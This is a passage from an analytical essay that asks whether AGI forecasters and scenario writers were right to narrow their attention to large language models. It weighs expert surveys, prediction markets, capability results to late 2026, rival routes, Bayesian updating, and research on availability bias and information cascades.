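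AAAI's respondents also weren't typical of the people building the largest models. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Academics may judge the companies' methods more independently, but they have less access to the newest systems and more to gain if other approaches turn out to matter. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) asked for funding across many approaches, which would benefit its members, and made the good point that neural networks had themselves once been underappreciated.

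### Support for hybrids

AAAI came closer to asking about a route when it asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. Taken literally, these answers mean that most respondents expected a hybrid system. This fits the earlier result from Kilian and colleagues, whose respondents in 2022 rated a hybrid paradigm most likely to produce advanced AI.

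It is unclear what "half symbolic" means, though. Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof and sends it to a proof checker, which is a purely symbolic program. The language model does almost all of the computation, but the guarantee that the proof is correct comes almost entirely from the checker. A respondent could reasonably have called this system 50% symbolic, even though it is still on the language-model route.

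The evolutionary route also still had some support. Of the people who answered the questions on embodied AI, 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve it. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, 29.0% had ticked evolutionary methods, but that question was about human-level machines in general, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 35% represents only about 50 people, all of whom had chosen to answer questions about embodiment.

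Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, saw a more basic problem than missing components. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large circuits that pass signals in one direction. In his view, such circuits have to become enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and they work rather like a glorified lookup table. He thought this explained why they need so much data and why ordinary people can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. The article mentions probabilistic programming, a method for reasoning explicitly about uncertainty, as a possible alternative.

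If Russell is right, the difficulty affects most large neural networks, including an agent trained from scratch in a simulated world. His objection therefore supports the symbolic and probabilistic routes, but not several of the other alternatives to language models.

### Surveys that ask only about dates

The largest surveys hardly distinguish between routes. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

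Those definitions describe what machines can do, not how people build them. A researcher who expected emulated brains to meet them in 2047 would have given the same answer as one who expected language models to. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so progress in language models is the obvious explanation for the earlier dates, but the dates alone can't confirm it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that tested Cotra's inputs, now surveys a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry professionals, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel's findings. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which description would fit best. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post, objected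 that respondents had only these three choices. The choices differ in speed, so a panellist who expected a different kind of AI could not say so.

The panel's later definition of AGI is also mostly neutral about the route. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system that is commercially available, outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and has an "inference cost" of no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A company that rented out emulated workers might meet this definition, but inference cost is the price of running a trained model, so the question's writers probably had something like a language model in mind. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the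 median superforecaster in 2047.

The panellists' written reasons contain more about methods than their forecasts do. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

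Much of this disagreement was about the route. Most people who gave high probabilities thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with proof checkers and human collaborators. People who gave low probabilities often argued that language models fundamentally couldn't do such work. Several said it would take "entirely new architectures", and a common suggestion was to combine neural and symbolic methods. LEAP didn't count how many experts held each view, but their forecasts depended on which methods they trusted, unlike those of the respondents in 2012.

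OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. AAAI's respondents answered even earlier. Neither survey shows what the same people would say now, and those who doubted language models because of mathematics may well have changed their minds.

### Forecasts of what the first AGI will be

Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, asked about the route more directly and collected predictions from 267 people. In about October 2024, the median answer was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, leaving 5% and about 15% respectively for all other routes. The mean was lower because a minority gave deep learning a much smaller chance.

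Most of this remainder presumably covers symbolic systems, brain emulation and methods not yet invented. Deep learning is much broader than language models. It includes LeCun's proposed system, agents that learn in simulated worlds, and perhaps the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes describes. A forecaster could therefore put 95% on deep learning and still think that the successful route would probably not be language models.

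Users of Manifold, a prediction market, seemed to take that possibility seriously. In two of the markets listed beside *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, traders gave a 48% chance that the first AGI would be a large language model and a 19% chance that "tweaking" current language models would lead to AGI. Both figures date from before 2026. They don't necessarily conflict, since a trader might expect a language model to reach AGI only after changes too large to count as a tweak.

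The 48% depends heavily on what traders call a language model. In the comments on a similar market, *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, one trader said the model is only the engine of a car, useless without a gearbox. Another replied that training on language is the main way these systems become intelligent. Someone who agrees with the first trader would bet against a language model even if they expected AGI to be an agent with a language model inside it. That agent would count under the broader definition of the language-model route, so the probability on that definition should be considerably higher than 48%.

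A third trader complained that the market could hardly ever resolve to "no". If AGI hasn't arrived, language models might still produce it later. Asking which system reaches AGI first avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide which one did.

### Comparing opinion with scenarios

None of these polls gives a single clear probability for routes other than language models, so a comparison with scenarios has to use a range. The earlier comparison had nine works from 2021 onwards, not counting the two likely exceptions, and none of the nine develops another route.

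If each of the nine writers or teams had picked a route at random, in proportion to its probability, and routes other than language models had a combined probability of 5%, all nine works would leave those routes out about 63% of the time. At 15%, this would happen about 23% of the time, which is still unremarkable. At 52%, the probability that Manifold's traders left for something other than a language model, it would happen about once in 740 times.

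The real writers didn't choose at random, and some of them influenced one another. A writer who follows the most likely route would also choose language models if they had a 48% chance, as long as no single rival had a better one. The comparison therefore can't show that any of the writers made a mistake. It does show that leaving out other routes would be easy to defend if the Metaculus median applied to all of them, and much harder if the Manifold price did.

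In 2012, 39.6% of the researchers surveyed thought neural networks might help, and in 2024 website users gave deep learning a 95% probability of being the basis of the first AGI. These figures measure different things, so they can't show how much opinion narrowed. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same definition of AGI in different ways can move the median date by 10 to 15 years, and these two questions differ in much more than phrasing. Müller and Bostrom had hoped that someone would repeat their exact questionnaire over time, which would have measured the change much better.

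Opinion probably narrowed towards neural networks. By 2024 most forecasters expected the first AGI to be built around a large neural network, whereas in 2012 neural networks had been one of several approaches with similar support. Researchers agreed much less about whether the network would be a language model, and most respondents to AAAI's survey thought that scaling alone wouldn't be enough to produce AGI.

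Among the routes that scenario writers neglect, hybrid systems and neural networks that learn in some other way have the most expert support. Apart from Kilian's team and Byrnes, hardly any scenario writer has worked out what would happen if one of them came first. Brain emulation, which did disappear from scenarios after 2020, had almost no support among leading AI researchers even when Hanson and Bostrom were writing about it.

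## Whether results since 2020 justified the narrowing

In 2020, GPT-3 almost always failed when asked to reverse the letters of a word. Five years later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score. Language models can now do much of what sceptics doubted they ever would, though researchers still disagree about how far this approach can go.

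### What the systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays experienced programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's "time horizon" is how long a task takes people when the agent's chance of completing it is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

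In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make any particular horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes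 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which if anything makes the more recent growth more impressive.

Language models also do a growing share of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

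METR staff also examined Anthropic from the inside. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these estimates.

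In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the *AI 2027* team (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work, leaving an easier setting for another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step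 follows from the ones before. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

Claude is a large language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), so under the broad definition the announced result belongs to the language-model route. But text prediction doesn't deserve all the credit, because Lean is a purely symbolic program and a person chose the direction.

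The other results also come from this route. METR describes the systems it measures as public language models. OpenAI attributes its latest generation of models to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It built its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. In each case developers started with a model trained on text, then trained it further with rewards and gave it tools.

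OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports two scores that bear on older doubts about the language-model route. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Many people would once have expected an agent trained in simulated worlds to do better than a language model on ARC-AGI-3.

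### The case for a large update

In 2020 the evidence for the language-model route was a smooth scaling curve and a model that made mistakes with three-digit sums. Sceptics then named the obstacles, including abstract reasoning and problems unlike anything in the training text. Developers have overcome much of this without replacing the text-trained model at the core. Two Millennium Prize problems were solved within about fifteen months of LEAP's survey, in which the median expert thought it unlikely that even one would be solved by 2030.

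Progress on the measures that researchers follow most closely has sped up, and language models are helping to produce their own successors. If language models were going to stall well short of AGI, we would expect some slowing by now. No other route has a comparable record. A writer who gave language models the same chance of leading to AGI in December 2026 as in 2020 would be ignoring a great deal of evidence.

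The evidence is weaker for work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers, which gives reinforcement learning something definite to reward. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

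Ordinary office work is harder for language models than the benchmarks suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with companies' internal data. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's did.

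It isn't clear how much these weaknesses strengthen the case for the other routes. Text-trained models might be unable to acquire some ability that another system would have to supply. Or judgment may be improving later than programming did because it is harder to reward. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well, which favours the second explanation, but the first is still reasonable.

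### The other routes since 2020

Brain mapping has made real progress from a very low starting point. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and another team used it to build a simple simulation that predicted which neurons control feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation might need. Bostrom's 2014 guess that emulation wouldn't succeed within fifteen years looks likely to be right.

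Agents trained from scratch did very well in games before 2020. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In 2023, DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, partly by practising inside its own learned model of the game. This was difficult because collecting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, but it is still far from doing a day's work in an office.

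LeCun's alternative has also produced working systems. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract features of a scene instead of words. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. LeCun then left Meta to found a company based on this approach. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to found one focused on learning from experience. Both companies are too new for their results to be strong evidence for or against the narrowing.

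Symbolic hybrids have perhaps done best, but mostly when they included a language model. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which drew on three routes from the 2012 poll, combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and used Lean to check the proofs. It contributed to a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Methods that language models absorbed

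Developers used methods from the other routes in systems such as AlphaProof, so those routes did not simply lose. They made learning from rewards, which had been central to game-playing agents, a main part of training language models, and they took proof checkers from the symbolic tradition. Someone who said in 2012 that advanced AI would need logic or rewards was at least partly right, and so were the respondents to AAAI's survey who doubted that scaling alone would be enough.

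Very few of the alternatives to language models have failed in the sense that people tried them seriously and met an obstacle they couldn't get past. Brain emulation, for example, is still a tiny field, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what it could do with more money. Comparing the routes by their results is still partly fair, because investors chose language models partly for their results. But the lack of results elsewhere should count for less than the results language models have produced.

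Absorbing methods from other routes makes language models more likely to reach AGI first. If a rival group finds a useful training method, a large company can often copy it within months and run it on chips it already owns. However, absorption also means that the claim that language models will get there first gives planners less information about the winning system. Under the broad definition, even a system that spent nearly all its training learning from experience could count as a language model.

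Other ideas are harder to combine with language models. A company can't improve Claude by adding a scanned brain to it, and a system that starts with most of the internet can't learn everything from its own experience. If AGI turns out to require brain scanning or learning from experience alone, companies would have to build something new, though their money and data centres might still give them an advantage.

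### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how much results like these should change a forecast. In an example with invented numbers, a writer in 2020 gives language models a 20% chance of reaching AGI first and everything else an 80% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the results since then are 20 times as likely if language models get there first as they are if something else does. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. Language models now have a probability of about 83%, and everything else has about one chance in six.

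The most debatable number is the factor of 20, which depends on how much success we should expect from language models before they get stuck, if their getting stuck is the only reason the other route arrives first. Someone who thinks they would have got stuck at schoolroom arithmetic should use a large factor, while someone who always expected them to master programming and mathematics but then fail at running a company should use a much smaller one.

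It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Longer task horizons, new proofs and faster research all depend heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so they should not be treated as three separate successes. If each were three times as likely under the language-model hypothesis as under the alternative, multiplying the three ratios to get 27 would be valid only if the results were independent given each hypothesis. If one underlying advance explains all three, the combined factor is closer to three.

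| Chance given to language models in 2020 | Evidence 5 times likelier | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

Most of the table supports making language models the main subject of a set of scenarios, but only the bottom right corner comes close to justifying a set about nothing else. At 83%, a team writing six scenarios could devote five to language models and one to another route without exaggerating that route's chances. The team also needn't allocate scenarios by probability. If other routes have a one in six chance, preparing for them is worthwhile if it would avert a loss more than six times the cost of preparing.

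The decision is harder because the remaining probability is spread over several routes. Divided equally among four, it gives each about 4%, so preparation specific to one route would have to avert a loss 24 times its cost to be worthwhile. A team might reasonably decide that emulation doesn't meet that threshold before 2035 but brain-like learning does. The arithmetic doesn't justify leaving out all four without checking whether each one meets it.

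The narrowing also has to be judged by the evidence available at the time. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, when the main evidence was GPT-3 and the scaling laws. If that evidence was three times as likely under the language-model hypothesis as otherwise, a writer who had given the hypothesis a 20% chance should have raised that to about 43%. This was enough to make language models a good subject for one story, but not to expect that nearly every later set of scenarios would need no other subject. The proofs of 2026 came too late to be anyone's reason for narrowing a set in 2024 or 2025.

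### Alexander's argument from the age of a technique

Scott Alexander, who had found no break in the trend when he reviewed Cotra's forecast, offers a different defence of the narrowing in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). It responds to people who say that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander grants that AGI needs one, but argues that the new paradigm could arrive about as soon as believers in language models expect AGI.

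He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning assumes that we are looking at a random moment in a technique's reign. If the technique is *a* years old, the chance that an equally important successor appears within *t* years is then

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

Alexander dates the Transformer and the language model to 2017, so their age in years, *a*, is nine. The chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. He dates modern deep learning to about 2010, which makes it 16 years old, so the chance of an equally large successor reaches 25% in a little over five years. People who think AGI requires a change of that size should take seriously the possibility that it comes around 2030.

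The rule uses almost no information, so it is hard to refute and nobody should rely on it heavily. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multi-layer perceptron (an early form of neural network), it would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark by 1979. The next one on his list is deep learning, in 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of waiting that long, so this doesn't contradict it, but it shows how wide the range of plausible dates is.

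The answer also depends on which technique has to be replaced. If the missing idea is only as big as the reasoning methods of 2024, the rule gives a 25% chance of finding it within eight months. If it is as big as the multi-layer perceptron, reaching a 25% chance takes about 20 years. Alexander thinks the smaller changes are the relevant ones, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. LeCun would largely agree, since his proposal keeps deep learning. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

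A major successor might also not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such successors would be enough, the 25% falls to 12.5%. Alexander does address the delay after a discovery. He notes that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He also expects a growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make the wait shorter than the rule suggests.

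### Whether the extrapolation still works

Alexander goes further and argues that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI even if AGI turns out to be something else. In the past, he says, new paradigms let scaling continue after old ones had stopped turning computation into results efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, so leading companies have no reason to risk a change. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which he expects progress to resume from where it stopped at about the same rate.

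This is fairly persuasive as a way to estimate dates. A forecaster who doesn't know what the next method will be has no better trend to use, and errors in both directions might roughly cancel. But a new method might not begin where the old one ended or improve at the same rate, since even LSTMs and Transformers followed different curves.

Alexander's supply of ideas also depends on people continuing to develop them. He says companies won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works, so the proposals have to come from academics, small companies or a neglected team inside a large one. If language models have drawn away most of the people who would have developed those proposals, fewer may be available than he supposes. "A few months" could then become several years, and the forecast's dates would be wrong too.

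Alexander's argument doesn't show what the system would be like, and he doesn't claim that it does. Extending the trend in METR's results gives only a date, as Cotra's calculation does. Someone who also inferred the system's design from the trend might get the year right but prepare for the wrong kind of system. The essay therefore gives good reason to keep short timelines, but not to write every scenario about language models.

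### Byrnes's replies

Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like learning to reach AGI first, had already answered two common arguments for ignoring such a route. One is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that large, profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first became possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Researchers in statistics were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework.

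Byrnes thinks the human brain is the best evidence for an undiscovered method. He describes the cortex as a largely uniform learning system that nobody yet understands, although the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome.

The human brain proves that a physical system can learn as people do, but not that its method is simple enough for someone to discover soon, or very different from what large neural networks already do. Some researchers think brains and these networks have a good deal in common. If they are right, the main "undiscovered" method may be one that companies have been scaling for years.

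The other reason for ignoring rival routes is the expectation that language models will become superintelligent first, or will invent whatever comes next. Byrnes doesn't believe they will ever become superintelligent, with any amount of additional training or tools. He expects them to help researchers invent the successor, much as search engines and programming libraries do, but not to become researchers themselves.

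Byrnes adds that it wouldn't matter much if he were wrong and language models did invent the new kind of system. Most safety researchers already study the period in which language models do the research. He wants to know what happens afterwards, when people have to deal with the new system, and that question is the same whether people or language models invent it. A scenario in which language models make the discovery still has to describe what they discover. This is his better reply, because it doesn't depend on a prediction about what language models can't do.

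### The Riemann analogy after the proof

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why a missing idea might stay missing. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and he wasn't sure that billions of dollars of investment would have changed that. He also didn't think its difficulty meant that the proof had to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis.

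Part of the analogy holds up well. A problem can resist talented people for 167 years and still have a solution, and outsiders may get little warning before it appears. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version, which gave specialists only weeks of notice. This weakens any inference from decades of failure that no better learning algorithm exists.

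The point about elegance has fared worse so far. The most famous example of a hard problem that might have a simple answer currently has an enormous one. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Formal code is always longer than ordinary mathematics, though, and mathematicians may yet find a short proof. Experts have already unpacked the October proof.

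The proof most weakens the comparison of language models to search engines and programming libraries, because no library ever supplied the crucial suggestion in a proof of this importance. It is now much easier to imagine a language model supplying such a suggestion in the search for a new learning algorithm. That makes it more likely that the new paradigm, if there is one, will come from a company that already has the best language models, and *AI 2027* had assumed something similar.

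Byrnes still has an answer to the proof. Before it appeared, he had already stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because chess engines also keep improving at chess. He said instead that language models struggle more the further they move from what people have already done, and he contrasted them with the mathematicians who invented mathematics without a proof checker. Claude had Lean to check its proof and Alpöge to choose the direction. METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that choosing what to work on is still a weakness.

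Whether this weakness would stop language models from inventing a new kind of learner depends on how easily they could test their ideas. If Byrnes is right that such a learner would need very little computation, thousands of agents could each try a different design, which would make automated discovery more likely than he allows. But he also expects a promising design to look irrelevant until it is nearly finished. An agent might therefore discard the right learning algorithm because the first hundred experiments showed nothing, whereas it could check a step in the Riemann proof at once.

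## Evidence for herding and availability

Availability and herding might explain why so many scenario sets cover only language models. The results since 2020 are good enough to make language models the main subject of most scenarios, but they don't explain the absence of other subjects. Psychologists and economists have studied both effects for decades, mostly by asking students about cars, elections, balls in urns and the like. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on people who write AI scenarios, so the laboratory results have to be compared with what those writers published.

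### A diagram with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment that put students in a position much like that of someone reading about a single route to advanced AI. They showed the students a fault tree, a diagram that set out reasons why a car might not start. (Barrett and Baum later drew the same kind of diagram for AI catastrophes.) The tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch.

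Other students saw a diagram with three of the six branches missing. The faults on those branches belonged under "all other problems", so that category should have grown by the amount that students who saw the full diagram assigned to the missing branches. The researchers repeated part of the study with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave it | Missing probability they moved to "other" |
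|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People spread most of the missing probability over the branches they could still see. The mechanics did better than the students but still moved less than half of the probability they should have, and there were only 29 mechanics in the two groups combined.

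Questions about AI often have the same form. The Metaculus question on the first AGI named deep learning and grouped every other route under the answer "no". The median forecaster gave "no" 5%. In the table, people gave "other" between 30% and 49% of its correct share. If the Metaculus forecasters made an error of the same size, their 5% should have been between 10% and 17%. This is only an illustration, because someone who has thought about AI for years may have a better list of routes in mind than a student has of car faults.

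In a second study, people who saw a diagram with missing branches also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. Similarly, someone who has read only about language models and doubts that they will reach AGI might conclude that AGI is far away. The same reasoning appears in the many scenarios where stagnation is the only alternative to progress in language models.

### Imagined events and newspaper stories

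Availability can also make a route seem more likely because people have pictured it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Students who had imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who had imagined a Ford win. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

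Carroll's other experiment had a more mixed result. In it, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but didn't predict a better record.

*AI 2027* describes language models taking over AI research almost month by month, and hardly any scenario describes brain-like learning in similar detail. Carroll's results suggest that this difference could affect readers' estimates even if they learned nothing new about the technology. The effect would probably be larger for casual readers than for people with firm views about AI, and the experiments don't show how long it lasts.

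News coverage may matter too. Slovic and colleagues report that when people estimated how many Americans die from each of 41 causes, their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths two newspapers reported. The correlation was stronger when the researchers held the true death rates constant. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, but the papers printed about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. The researchers couldn't tell whether the papers had shaped people's beliefs or printed what readers already cared about.

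Ease of recall is often a sensible guide to how common something is, because common things are easier to remember. Language models come to mind easily partly because they work and a billion people use them. Availability becomes an error only when a writer treats this familiarity as extra evidence, on top of the results that produced it.

### When more scenarios make judgment worse

Adding the missing routes may distort planners' probability estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock described a similar exercise with political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), the experts imagined various ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

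The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that never happened. It did the most harm to the forecasts of "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas, when they specialised in the country concerned. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, but here the hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and did better.

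In AI, a hedgehog who has believed since 2020 that scaling explains nearly everything would have predicted the past six years very well. A fox who seriously considered emulation, evolved agents and quantum machine learning might have overestimated all three.

The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, but estimates in the fault-tree study had to add up to 100, which helps with Tetlock's problem. If Tetlock's experts had scaled their figures down to the same total, each would have fallen by more than a third, and a 10% chance would have become about 6%. Planners can therefore list the other routes more safely if they also make the probabilities add up to 100%. If a vivid scenario about brain emulation gives no probability, readers may think it much more likely than its writer does.

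The experiments also don't show which estimates were right. Students who saw the full fault tree may have given minor faults too large a share just because the diagram mentioned them. In the table, "correct" means only that a share matches the estimates of people who saw every branch.

### How a cascade settles on the wrong answer

Herding requires other people, whereas availability can affect someone working alone. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even perfectly rational people can herd. In an information cascade, each person sees what earlier people chose and has good reason to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

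Suppose people take turns predicting whether route A or route B will reach AGI first, and both seem equally likely at the start. Each person gets a private clue that is right two times in three. They can see earlier predictions but not the clues behind them.

1. The first person follows their clue.
2. The second person works out the first clue from the first choice. If their own clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.
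3. If the first two people both chose A, the third chooses A even with a clue that favours B. The two earlier choices outweigh one clue, though only just, and the odds are still 5 to 4 in favour of A.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A with either clue, so the third choice is uninformative. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone after them.

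The first two people both choose the right route with a probability of 5/9 and the wrong one with a probability of 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. In a long queue, the chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7

or about 29%. One person who relied only on their own clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so a hundred people in a queue do hardly better than one. If just nine people pooled their clues and took the majority view, they would be wrong only about 14% of the time.

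People with a reputation for good judgment can start a cascade even faster. If the first person's clue is right 80% of the time and everyone else's is right two times in three, everyone else should follow the first person, even when their own clue points the other way. The group is then wrong 20% of the time, which is better than 29%, but its apparent consensus comes from one person.

Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that cascades are fragile. Since everyone knows the consensus depends on very little information, a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it. Other causes of conformity, such as punishment for dissenters or a product that becomes more useful as more people buy it, tend to grow stronger with time.

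### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns with different mixtures of balls. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls. In most rounds where the earlier guesses gave someone good reason to ignore their own ball, a cascade formed, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

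Other experiments suggest that people copy less than they should. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 experiments. To earn the most, participants should have abandoned their own clue whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds against it were greater than about two to one. This reluctance costs the individual money but helps everyone later in the queue, because people's choices keep revealing their private evidence.

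In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists had about four months to exchange arguments but still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI at the end. Their dispute wasn't about technical routes, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters easily adopt one another's views.

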